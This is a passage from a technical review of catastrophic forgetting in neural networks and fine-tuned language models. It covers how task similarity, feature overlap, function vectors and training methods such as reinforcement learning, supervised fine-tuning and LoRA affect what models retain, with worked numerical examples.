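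To test whether the readout was causing the slowdown, Ren and colleagues restored its original weights before training on the new tasks. The model then learned the tasks considerably better, though it did not regain all of its lost plasticity. Resetting the last four layers as well gave only a modest further improvement. Across models, tasks and stages of training, restoring the readout tended to help more when the ratio had fallen further (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in order). Ren and colleagues used the reset to find the cause and do not recommend it for deployed models, because they did not examine how to keep the abilities gained during the long training.

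## Why do some pairs of tasks interfere more than others?

Two tasks interfere most when they use the same features but require different outputs from them. Tasks that share no features barely affect each other, and training changes the network little if it already performs the new task well. So in several experiments, moderately similar tasks caused the most forgetting. But this result depends on how the experimenters defined similarity and on how the network learned its first task.

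### A limit on how far old answers can move

Ramasesh and colleagues showed why with a simplified network, the frozen-feature model. It trains normally on the first task, and then every layer stays fixed except the output weights. For an input x, the output is

f(x) = θ₁g₁(x) + … + θₚgₚ(x),

where the g's are the activities in the last frozen layer and the θ's are the output weights.

On the second task, a step of gradient descent changes weight θₖ by −η·Σ e(x′)gₖ(x′). The sum runs over the new examples x′, and e(x′) is the slope of the loss at the output (for half the squared error, this is the output minus the target). Multiplying each weight's change by gₖ(x) and adding up gives the change in the answer to an old input x:

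Δf(x) = −η·Σ Θ(x, x′)·e(x′), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₖ gₖ(x)gₖ(x′).

Θ is the dot product of the two inputs' representations. This is the formula from the two-weight network, with a layer's activity in place of the raw inputs. A sum of products can't exceed the product of the two lists' lengths, so

|Δf(x)| ≤ η·‖Θ(x)‖·‖e‖,

where Θ(x) lists the overlaps between x and every new example and e lists the errors.

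For example, if an old input has overlaps of 3 and 4 with two new examples, the list of overlaps has length 5. If the errors on those examples are 0.6 and 0.8, the list of errors has length 1, so with η = 0.1 the old answer can move by at most 0.5, and here it moves by the full 0.5. With errors of 0.8 and −0.6, the limit is the same, but the two contributions cancel and the old answer doesn't move.

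Training on an unrelated task does little harm because the overlaps are small. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlaps are large but the errors are close to zero, because the network has already learned the answers. Harm requires both overlap and error, as in the two-weight network. In a version of the model with one more trainable layer and a separate output head for each task, the harm also depends on the dot product of the two heads. If the heads are at right angles, training on one task doesn't change the answers to the other.

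Ramasesh and colleagues also varied the angle in their rotated-features example and found less forgetting when the two tasks' activity was further apart. The model is less suitable for networks like Masarczyk and colleagues' VGG-19, where changes to the lower layers caused most of the forgetting.

### What the first task teaches the network to tell apart

Two experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to distinguish two animals or two objects, and then learned a second pair. It forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the other, the network first learned four classes, such as deer, dogs, ships and trucks, and then two more animals or two more objects. This time, its performance dropped more on the old classes that resembled the new ones.

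Overlap depends on what the network has learned to represent. Learning only to tell deer from dogs doesn't require a network to represent animals and objects differently. Any second task then overlaps with the first, and a more similar one causes less forgetting. The four-class network had to separate animals from objects, so learning new objects causes little forgetting of the animals. The one exception was trucks in VGG, which behaved more like the animals.

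If this is right, teaching a network to treat unfamiliar pictures as different should reduce forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues added an "other" category to the first task, containing pictures from classes in neither task, and the network did forget less.

They then varied similarity gradually by blending each second-task picture with a first-task picture and mixing the labels in the same proportion. Forgetting was worst at an intermediate blend. However, blends that are mostly first-task pictures also work as replay, which would reduce forgetting regardless of the network's representations.

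### Reusing a unit or recruiting an idle one

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, controlled similarity more precisely by using networks to generate the tasks. Each of the two tasks came from its own "teacher", a fixed network with random weights, and a "student" network learned to reproduce the teachers' outputs on random inputs. In the simplest version, each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, enough to learn both tasks, with a separate output head for each task. The similarity V was the dot product of the teachers' weight vectors, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical).

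Forgetting was low at both ends of this scale and highest in the middle. Students whose second teacher was similar to the first learned the second task faster at first, but their error then stopped falling at a moderate level. Only students whose second teacher was almost unrelated to the first learned the second task nearly perfectly.

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, traced the middle peak to individual units. By the end of the first task, one of the student's units had aligned with the teacher and the other was nearly idle. What happened next depended on the second teacher:

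- When it was unrelated, the idle unit learned the new task and the specialised unit barely moved.
- When it was identical, the specialised unit moved briefly and then returned, while the idle unit stayed mostly idle.
- When it was moderately similar, the student used both units, and the specialised unit moved away from the first task for good.

The title refers to Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail. Gradient descent similarly adjusts a unit used for the old task because it already gives partly correct answers on the new one, even though an unused unit could learn the new task without harming the old one.

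A constructed example shows why the damage peaks in the middle. Suppose the specialised unit is linear and moves a fraction V of the way from the first teacher's weights to the second's, so that it moves further when the tasks are more similar. If both weight vectors have length 1 and the inputs are standard random numbers, the average loss on the old task is

V²(1 − V).

This is 0 when V is 0, because the unit doesn't move, and 0 when V is 1, because the unit has no distance to move. At V = 0.5 it is 0.125. The real student follows more complicated equations but shows the same two trends. As similarity rises, the specialised unit moves faster after the switch, and reusing it harms the old task less.

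Lee and colleagues found signs of the same trade-off in a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They switched off units one at a time and found that performance on the first task depended mostly on one or two of them. These units generally mattered more to the second task when the tasks were more similar. The comparison doesn't show that reusing the units caused the forgetting. They also left open whether their explanation holds for other networks, where groups of units might play the role of single ones.

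Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from an intervention in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*. In students with ten hidden units, they froze the five with the largest output weights for the first task. This greatly reduced forgetting at intermediate similarity, and the students learned the second task about as well as without freezing. Freezing random units or the least important ones left substantially more forgetting, so the benefit depended on which units were frozen.

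When Lee and colleagues used replay, mixing one old example into training for every new one, moderately similar tasks were still the hardest. For these pairs, erasing the network and training it on both tasks from scratch gave better results on the old and new tasks alike than continuing from the first task's weights.

The explanation assumes that units specialise during the first task, which they don't always do. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* that specialisation depends heavily on a network's starting weights. With some starting weights, both units learned the same thing, which left no idle unit for the second task. The student then reused both units, and forgetting simply fell as the tasks became more similar. Forgetting followed the same pattern in specialised students when the second output head started with large,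 unequal weights, which also encouraged reuse.

Marchetta and colleagues seem to report the reverse. In their student networks, forgetting peaked at intermediate similarity when the task changed before the units had specialised, and fell steadily with similarity when it changed afterwards. But by an unspecialised network, Jarvis and colleagues meant a finished solution with redundant units, while Marchetta and colleagues meant a network early in training. Marchetta and colleagues also compared their specialised students at equal progress on the second task, rather than at the end of training. These differences may explain the conflict, but no experiment has yet varied them separately.

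### Familiar features, different answers

Tasks can be similar in the features they need or in how the readout combines those features. Lee, Goldt and Saxe give the example of sorting digits into odd and even, then into low and high. The same features could serve both tasks, but the readout has to combine them differently. Counting blue squares and then red circles needs new features but could use the same readout.

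Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, derived a formula that separates the two kinds of similarity. It describes a linear network that learns two tasks in turn with one shared set of weights:

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1),

where a is the similarity of the input features and b is the similarity of the readouts. A retention of 1 means that the network has forgotten nothing, and 0 means that it performs the first task no better than before it learned it. Negative values mean that it performs worse than that. The formula gives these values:

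| | Unrelated readouts (b = 0) | Half-similar readouts (b = 0.5) | Same readout (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features (a = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-similar features (a = 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Same features (a = 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Forgetting is worst in the bottom left, where familiar features need unrelated answers. New features with familiar answers (top right) cause no forgetting. The last column shows the usual pattern, in which forgetting is worst at intermediate feature similarity, but retention there never falls below 0.94. If b is less than about 0.94, the pattern disappears and forgetting always increases with feature similarity.

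Hiratani tested this with a non-linear network on a version of the handwritten-digit task. Shuffling the pixels between tasks, which changes the input features, left retention high, but changing how the underlying variables map to the correct answers pushed retention below chance.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe studied non-linear students with separate output heads and found that, for a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when features and readouts were about equally similar. Peak forgetting was lowest when the features were unrelated and the readouts identical, but by the end of training the student had forgotten least when both were identical.

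*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) defines similarity as the number of classes that a later task shares with the first one. Forgetting rose steadily as that number fell, with no peak at intermediate similarity. Shared classes give the network new examples of what it learned before, so they probably act as replay. The classes that differ may also use many of the same visual features, so even the least similar task may not be unrelated in the frozen-feature model's sense. Fine-tuned language models can show yet another pattern.

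### How much room a feature has

Masip and colleagues explain forgetting through changes to individual features. They write a layer's activity for an input x as a sum,

a(x) = f₁(x)φ₁ + … + fₙ(x)φₙ,

where fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the input, and φᵢ is its feature vector, whose length sets how strongly the layer encodes it. Masip and colleagues measure how much of the layer a feature has to itself by its allocated capacity:

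Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum covers every feature in the layer, including feature i.

Two feature vectors of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1/(1 + 0) = 1. At an angle of 60 degrees, their dot product is 0.5, and each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the first vector then shrinks to half its length, its dot products with itself and with the other vector both fall to 0.25. Its capacity falls to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.5, while the other vector's rises to 0.94. If the two had been at right angles, shrinking the first would have left its capacity at 1.

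Later training can rotate a feature vector or change its length, and either change can cause forgetting in two ways. First, the vector can lose capacity by rotating towards others (overlap) or by shrinking while it overlaps with them (fading). A readout then picks up more of the other features along with the intended one, and later layers can't undo the damage. Second, the readout can become misaligned with the vector, even if the vector keeps its full capacity. Adjusting the readout can repair this.

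A second simulation supports the idea that length and overlap act together. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues trained a small network on tasks built from known features, with replay, and fitted an equation to the changing lengths of the feature vectors. Short vectors that overlapped heavily with others shrank most, especially soon after the network first met the feature. Long vectors were much more stable, even when they overlapped heavily. More superposition doesn't always mean more forgetting. But the equation describes changes in length, not accuracy, and replay protected the old features throughout.

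### Which features new training disturbs

To work out when training moves a feature vector, Masip and colleagues used a model with a single readout w, whose output is w·a(x). Three quantities determine the result:

- γⱼ = w·φⱼ is how strongly the readout responds to feature j.
- Σᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢ(x)fⱼ(x) over the new task's examples, which is large if features i and j are often active together.
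- βᵢ is the average of y(x)fᵢ(x), where y(x) is the correct answer. It shows what feature i says about the answer.

For half the squared error, the gradient for φᵢ is the output error times fᵢ(x) times w. Averaging over the new task gives the expected step:

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼΣᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w.

The sum in the brackets describes the answers the network currently gives when feature i is active, and βᵢ describes the answers it should give. The vector moves along the readout's direction until the two match.

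Suppose the network has only one feature, which is always active at strength 1. Its vector and the readout are both (1, 0), so the network always outputs 1. If the correct answer on the new task is 1, the error in the brackets is 1 − 1 = 0 and nothing changes. If the correct answer is −1, the error is 1 + 1 = 2, and with η = 0.1 the first step shortens the vector to (0.8, 0).

In the best case, the new task never activates the old features. Every term in the brackets is then zero, so the old vectors stay where they are, although weight decay can still shrink them. In the worst case, the new task activates the old features strongly but requires them to count towards the opposite answer. Masip and colleagues also point to features that are active but irrelevant to the new task (βᵢ near 0). Training still moves their vectors but does nothing to keep them readable.

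They tested this in a simulation with 80 features, a layer of 20 units and five tasks in sequence. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks activated separate features. When all the tasks activated the same features, the network lost 21% of its accuracy on old tasks if the features had the same roles in each task, 33% if they counted towards opposite answers, and slightly more, 36%, if their roles were unrelated.

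CKA did not detect the 21% loss. The old readout no longer fit the longer feature vectors, but a new linear probe recovered nearly all of that loss. When the two tasks had opposite answers, even a new probe lost 16%, although the vectors had grown longer and gained capacity. Masip and colleagues suggest that training had rearranged the vectors relative to one another. For example, a task that adds one feature and subtracts another is easy to read if the two vectors point in roughly opposite directions. If later training turns them to point in roughly the same direction, the features become much harder to separate, however long the vectors are.

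### More readouts and more layers

Each readout can pull a feature vector only along its own direction. A vector at right angles to a readout has no effect on its output. In a layer of 20 units, one readout leaves 19 independent directions free, five independent readouts leave 15, and 20 leave none. When Masip and colleagues increased the number of readouts per task in a simulation where all tasks activated the same features, old features lost more capacity. Extra readouts made no difference when the tasks used separate features.

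Adding layers also made forgetting worse, even though the layers were linear and so didn't let the network compute anything new. When tasks shared features, deeper networks lost almost all of the old features' capacity. When tasks had separate features, deeper networks lost little capacity but still forgot, apparently because the vectors had grown longer and the old readouts received values that were too large.

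Masip and colleagues conjecture that depth does damage because a feature in a late layer depends on every layer before it. If three successive layers each shrink a signal to 80% of its strength, about 51% is left. In their account, any one layer can weaken a feature, but all of them must stay coordinated to preserve its direction.

### Five tasks in a vision transformer

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues therefore studied a small vision transformer with six blocks using a crosscoder, which finds candidate features shared by several versions of a network. The transformer learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10 two at a time, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars. Each pair was a task with its own output head. For each task, the researchers followed the five features with the largest product of β and γ, meaning those that best predicted the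 answer and that the output head relied on most.

As the network learned new tasks, these features stayed active, but their relationship to the correct answer changed. Many seemed to represent backgrounds such as grass or asphalt, which appear in pictures of almost anything. This is close to the theory's worst case, in which later tasks activate the old features but use them differently.

In the last layer, the features' overlap with one another changed little, but their vectors became shorter, except after the second task, when the vectors for the first task grew longer. Cats and cars are much like dogs and trucks, and the two tasks used their features in similar ways.

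To test whether misaligned readouts caused the forgetting, Masip and colleagues rebuilt each task's output head by combining the crosscoder's current feature vectors, weighting each by its importance when the network had just learned the task. If the vectors had only moved, this should have restored the accuracy. It did for the first task but helped the others only marginally, so the researchers concluded that fading was the main cause of forgetting in this network.

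That conclusion depends on the crosscoder, whose features are only approximations. A head built from inaccurate vectors would also fail, even if the network still held the information. Training a new linear probe on each old task would test this more directly. By the capacity formula, a shrinking vector loses capacity only if it overlaps with others, so fading can't be the whole explanation. Some overlap is likely here, since the crosscoder has 192 features for a layer of 128 units, and 192 vectors can't all be at right angles in 128 dimensions.

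In the earlier layers, the first and fourth blocks, the old features' vectors instead grew longer and gained capacity as the network learned more tasks. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that early layers hardly changed. These layers may still have contributed to forgetting, because longer vectors can cause errors in a readout trained on shorter ones, as they did in the simulation.

Masip and colleagues describe all of this as preliminary. It comes from four training runs of one small network on one set of pictures.

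The cause of forgetting also seemed to change with the test setting. When the same network used one shared output head to choose among all the classes seen so far, the vectors shrank less and overlap increased more. A shared head puts extra pressure on old features because every new picture is a negative example of every old class. If a picture of a frog activates a feature that the head links to dogs, training weakens that link. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this pressure is strong only while the network still assigns a substantial probability to "dog" for the frog picture.

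## What changes inside a language model when it is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning usually leaves most of a language model's existing mechanisms in place and changes when the model uses them. In several experiments, researchers traced forgetting to these changes and partly reversed it without retraining the model on the old task. Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, apparently because it keeps the model's answers closer to those it would have given before.

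### A thin wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. They trained one model to count how often a given letter appeared in a string, mostly using the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every training example right by counting a's as before and adding one.

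Fine-tuning at a low learning rate seems to have left the model's ability to count a's in place and added a small, localised change on top. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper, because the old ability keeps running underneath and the wrapper only alters its result. Deleting 5 to 15 units restored the model's ability to count a's and lowered its performance on the new task. The experimenters had searched for units whose removal would help with the old task, but removing a few units is unlikely to create a counting mechanism that wasn't there. A linear probe could also still recover the number of a's from the model's activity.

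Retraining the fine-tuned models on the old task restored their accuracy within 100 to 3,000 steps. Recovery was faster if the model had been trained more on the letter b before fine-tuning. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's instead of a's needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at a higher learning rate. But fine-tuning didn't always preserve the old ability. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate tenfold made the probe less accurate on models that had rarely been trained on b.

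Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned several models to stop writing plot twists. After one version of this training, a model included twists in only 12% of its stories, the same rate as a control model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training both models to write twists, the first included one in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Jain and colleagues warn that if a model's safety training is also only a wrapper, fine-tuning on an unrelated task could remove it by accident.

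*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics are better at entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. Largely the same circuit does this before and after fine-tuning. With a fine-tuned model's weights, the original model's circuit alone outperformed the whole original model. Most of the gain came from better handling of information about the position of the right object.

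### How to build a function vector

If fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place, a model may forget a task because prompts no longer trigger the ability to do it. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* using function vectors, which are patterns of activity that trigger a task. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors in 2023.

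The method relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model that reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" will probably continue with "small". To build the function vector for a task, the researchers:

1. run the model on many prompts with correct examples and average each attention head's output at the last token;
2. run it on prompts with the examples' answers shuffled, so that it usually fails;
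3. replace one head's output in the shuffled run with its average from the first step, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes;
4. find the ten heads with the largest effect across a range of tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The third step is denoising activation patching. If the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 in the shuffled run to 0.3, that head has an effect of 0.2. The final sum has as many entries as a layer's activity, so researchers can add it to a layer while the model runs. Adding the antonym vector to Llama 2 7B, which has seven billion weights, made it much better at producing antonyms without examples in the prompt. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

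### Function vectors and forgetting

Jiang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four language models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on sequences of new tasks, and tested their general abilities along the way. In one test, HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a passage. After Llama 2 7B had learned five classification tasks, its score without examples in the prompt fell from 57.9% to 47.4%. With five solved examples, it fell from about 59% to 24.2%, roughly what guessing would give. The model could evidently still do part of the task without the examples, which should have helped it recognise the task but now misled it.

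Some abilities also came back without any attempt to restore them. In another sequence, the same model's score on counting objects fell to 67% of its original level after two tasks, then rose to 122% two tasks later.

To see whether function vectors followed these changes, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each test task's vector before and after fine-tuning. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When one model was fine-tuned on a sequence of text-generation tasks, this similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in its HellaSwag score (R² = 0.873), though only a handful of saved versions of the model were measured. Across 40 versions from different models and sequences, the relationship was clear for three of the four tests. The exception was object counting, where there was often no forgetting. Function-vector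 similarity was more closely related to performance than either the similarity of last-layer activity or the distance the weights had moved.

Jiang and colleagues also changed the vectors directly to test whether a shifted vector causes forgetting, which a correlation can't show. When they added the old task's original function vector to the fine-tuned model's activity, HellaSwag scores rose by 7.3 points on average. When they instead subtracted the vector of the task the model had just learned, one model's score rose from 39.5 to 49.1.

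The subtraction result is more convincing because subtracting the new task's vector supplies no information about the old task. Adding a function vector can improve performance even in a model that has forgotten nothing, as the antonym example shows, so a gain from adding it doesn't have to come from repairing damage. The reported result is also the best from five layers tried, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit.

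Jiang and colleagues explain the results by dividing the model's work into two parts. The probability of an answer is

P(answer | input) = Σ P(task | input) · P(answer | input, task),

where the sum covers the tasks the model might take the input to require. Suppose a model recognises the right task 90% of the time, answers 80% of questions correctly when it does, and is always wrong when it doesn't. It scores 72%. If fine-tuning reduces recognition to 40%, the score falls to 32%, even though the model is as good at the task itself as before. They conclude that forgetting in these models comes mainly from the first factor. New functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them, which agrees with the experiments on spurious forgetting.

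### Why less similar tasks caused more forgetting

In these models, forgetting was worse when the function vectors of the new task and the test task were less similar. This seems to contradict the work on small networks, where unrelated tasks did little harm and moderately similar ones often did the most. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a large language model has enough capacity to build new functions without overwriting old ones. In their account, a very different task adds a very different function, which makes it harder for the model to select the right one.

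The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the word "similar" refers to different things. A function vector describes what the model should do with a text, so it is closer to a readout than to a set of input features. All of these tasks involve reading text, so they probably share many features even when their function vectors differ. Hiratani's formula for linear networks predicts severe forgetting when tasks share features but need different answers. This is only an analogy, since nobody has measured both kinds of similarity in the same language model. But it fits another of the researchers' observations, that the similarity between two tasks' last-layer activity did not predict forgetting.

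Learning to generate text usually reduced general performance more than learning to classify it. In Llama 3 8B, average general performance fell by 10.7 points after one sequence of generation tasks and by 5.2 points after one sequence of classification tasks.

### Keeping function vectors in place during training

If shifted function vectors cause forgetting, a training method that holds them steady should reduce it. Jiang and colleagues added two penalties to the usual loss on the new task:

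loss = L_new + α₁ · Σ‖h_now − h_before‖² + α₂ · KL(p_now ‖ p_guided).

The first penalty covers the ten heads that make up the function vector. For each new-task input, it compares each head's current output with its output before the model began learning the task. The outputs can still change, but the penalty grows with the square of the change.

The second penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It compares p_now, the current model's answers, with p_guided, the answers the previous model gives after the researchers add the new task's function vector to one of its layers. That vector makes the previous model perform the new task using functions it already has. The penalty pulls the current model towards the same answers, which encourages it to reuse an existing function. Both penalties use only data from the new task.

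The table shows the effect on Llama 2 7B after five classification tasks. General performance is the average over six tests, with and without solved examples in the prompt. "Weight averaging" means mixing the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, a simpler method included for comparison.

| Model | General, no examples | General, with examples | Newly learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 54.4 | – |
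| After LoRA | 45.8 | 27.7 | 83.8 |
| After LoRA and weight averaging | 48.6 | 44.3 | 83.6 |
| After LoRA with both penalties | 49.8 | 53.2 | 85.5 |

In this case the penalties prevented nearly all the loss. Across the four training methods and four task sequences tested on this model, the average gain was 5.4 points without examples and 17.5 points with examples. Weight averaging also kept the function vectors steadier, although it does not penalize changes to them.

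The penalties didn't always help. When the researchers combined them with elastic weight consolidation on one sequence, performance on the newly learned tasks dropped by 8.8 points. General performance without examples in the prompt also fell slightly in some runs with another model, Mistral 7B. Each general test used only 190 questions, so a difference of a few points on one test could easily be chance, but the gains with examples in the prompt are too large and consistent to be explained that way.

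### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from people or other models, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by teaching a three-billion-weight language model mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the result was right, and nothing explicitly penalised moving away from the original model.

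Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, using different settings. Because a method that learns less will usually forget less, they compared the best trade-offs each method could achieve between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. With reinforcement learning, performance on older abilities stayed nearly constant as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar performance on the new task, but older abilities got substantially worse.

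They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' answers to questions from the new task. For one question it is

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) · ln(p₀(y) / p(y)),

where p₀(y) and p(y) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to answer y.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two fine-tuned models below are both right 99% of the time.

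| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Keeps the old balance between A and B | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Learns to answer B almost every time | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.20 |

Reinforcement learning tends to preserve a model's relative preferences among correct answers. If a model samples its own answers and training reinforces the correct ones, two correct answers A and B both become more likely, roughly in their old proportions. Supervised fine-tuning can shift the model toward B if the example answers happen to be B. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the original model. Neural networks don't generally satisfy those conditions, but they may show the same tendency.

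To test the idea more thoroughly, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. It could indicate "even" by naming any even digit. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One supervised version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted the results from all the training methods with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.71 in the language models.

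Because the network was small, the experimenters could also test this directly. For each picture, they calculated the correct set of label probabilities closest to the network's original ones, then used supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn according to those probabilities. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on, and supervised fine-tuning can have the same advantage with well-chosen answers.

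A further comparison on the chemistry task supports this. In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from its own answers and also learns to avoid wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on other models' answers, including wrong ones as examples to avoid, caused forgetting much like that of supervised fine-tuning.

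Measures of internal change were worse predictors. In the small network, the total size of the weight changes gave an R² of 0.34. Weighting each change by its estimated importance to the old task raised this only to 0.58, and changes in activity gave about the same. In the language models, though, reinforcement learning changed internal representations less than supervised fine-tuning did. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, measured with a variant of CKA that compares only neighbouring examples.

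Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on the new task should damage old abilities. The frozen-feature model offers a partial explanation, since larger errors on new examples can move old answers further. With the usual loss for language models, the error on a training answer is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it, so the error is 0.5 for an answer the model would give half of the time and 0.99 for one it would give 1% of the time. Training on unfamiliar answers therefore causes larger changes to everything that overlaps with them.

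### Small subnetworks or small changes?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models from before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. This seemed to offer a simpler explanation, that reinforcement learning has less opportunity to damage what the weights hold because it changes fewer of them.

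The changed weights were spread across the model, with a similar share in nearly every weight matrix in every layer. The changes to a matrix typically affected almost all of its independent directions. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model, with equal or slightly better test scores. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

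The training data again mattered more than the algorithm, as the next table shows. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers count it as reinforcement learning. The rows come from different models, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but the gap is very large.

| Method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unlike the model's own | About 7% |
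| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's own correct answers | 91% |
| DPO | Unlike the model's own | About 7% |
| DPO | Similar to the model's own | 81% |

But Shenfeld and colleagues found that the weights had stayed unchanged because of rounding. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at exactly 1. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the model performed identically, but those weights did change.

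Rounding would also explain why training only the changed weights gave almost the same model, because it would have left most of the frozen weights unchanged anyway. It may explain some of the overlap between runs too, because the number format has finer steps for small weights, and the same small weights would change each time. Training on a model's own kind of answers still makes many of the weight changes very small, but it doesn't confine learning to a separate part of the network, as methods that train only a few memory slots are designed to do.

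### Attention heads before and after fine-tuning

Rojas Nunez and colleagues compared the circuits of two models trained on chemistry questions, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, by learning masks over each model's attention heads. After two passes through the training data, the supervised model's circuit included 59.0% of the heads in the original circuit, and the reinforcement-learning model's circuit included 72.5%. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its old abilities, but it improved less on the new task.

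Circuits this large would share many heads with the original even if their heads were chosen at random. Elsewhere, the paper reports overlaps of 52% for supervised fine-tuning and 68% for reinforcement learning, along with the sizes of the circuits. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46% and 51% of the original heads, so the supervised fine-tuning circuit was only slightly more like the original than chance would make it. About a third of the gap between the two methods comes from the larger size of the reinforcement-learning circuit.

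The experiment also did not compare the methods from the same starting point. Reinforcement learning began from the supervised model, so we can't tell from the result what it would have done alone. It could have ended up with more of the original heads than the supervised model only by bringing heads back into the circuit. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that this may have happened, but variation in the mask search could produce the same pattern.

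A more basic problem is that the researchers found all the circuits using chemistry questions, the new task, but measured forgetting on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. They didn't look for the circuits behind those abilities, and an attention head that matters for chemistry may be irrelevant to programming. The results, which come from one model, are consistent with the idea that preserving circuits reduces forgetting, but the study didn't test this directly.

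One finding of the circuit study conflicts with *RL's Razor*. The reinforcement-learning model had a larger KL divergence from the original than the supervised model, yet it forgot less. But Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance on the new task, while Rojas Nunez and colleagues describe measuring it on the tests of old abilities. A model could stay close to its original answers on one set of questions and move away on the other. The distance in the circuit study also includes the supervised stage that came first. Both results could be right, but the circuit study shows that a change in a model's answers to old questions doesn't always mean that the answers got worse.

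### Intruder dimensions in LoRA

LoRA restricts the form of a change to the weights. If W₀ is one of the model's original weight matrices, the fine-tuned matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are the small trainable matrices, r is their rank and α is a constant that scales the update. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can affect. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that this often leaves a characteristic mark on the weights.

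They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition measures how far the input lies along one direction, v, multiplies that by a strength, σ, and outputs the result along another direction, u. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing strong parts. LoRA often added new strong parts whose output directions had little similarity to any of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions.

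A new direction can lie within the space that the old ones span. For example, an equal mixture of 100 original directions at right angles to one another has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them, so it isn't close to any single one, but it can still interfere with all 100.

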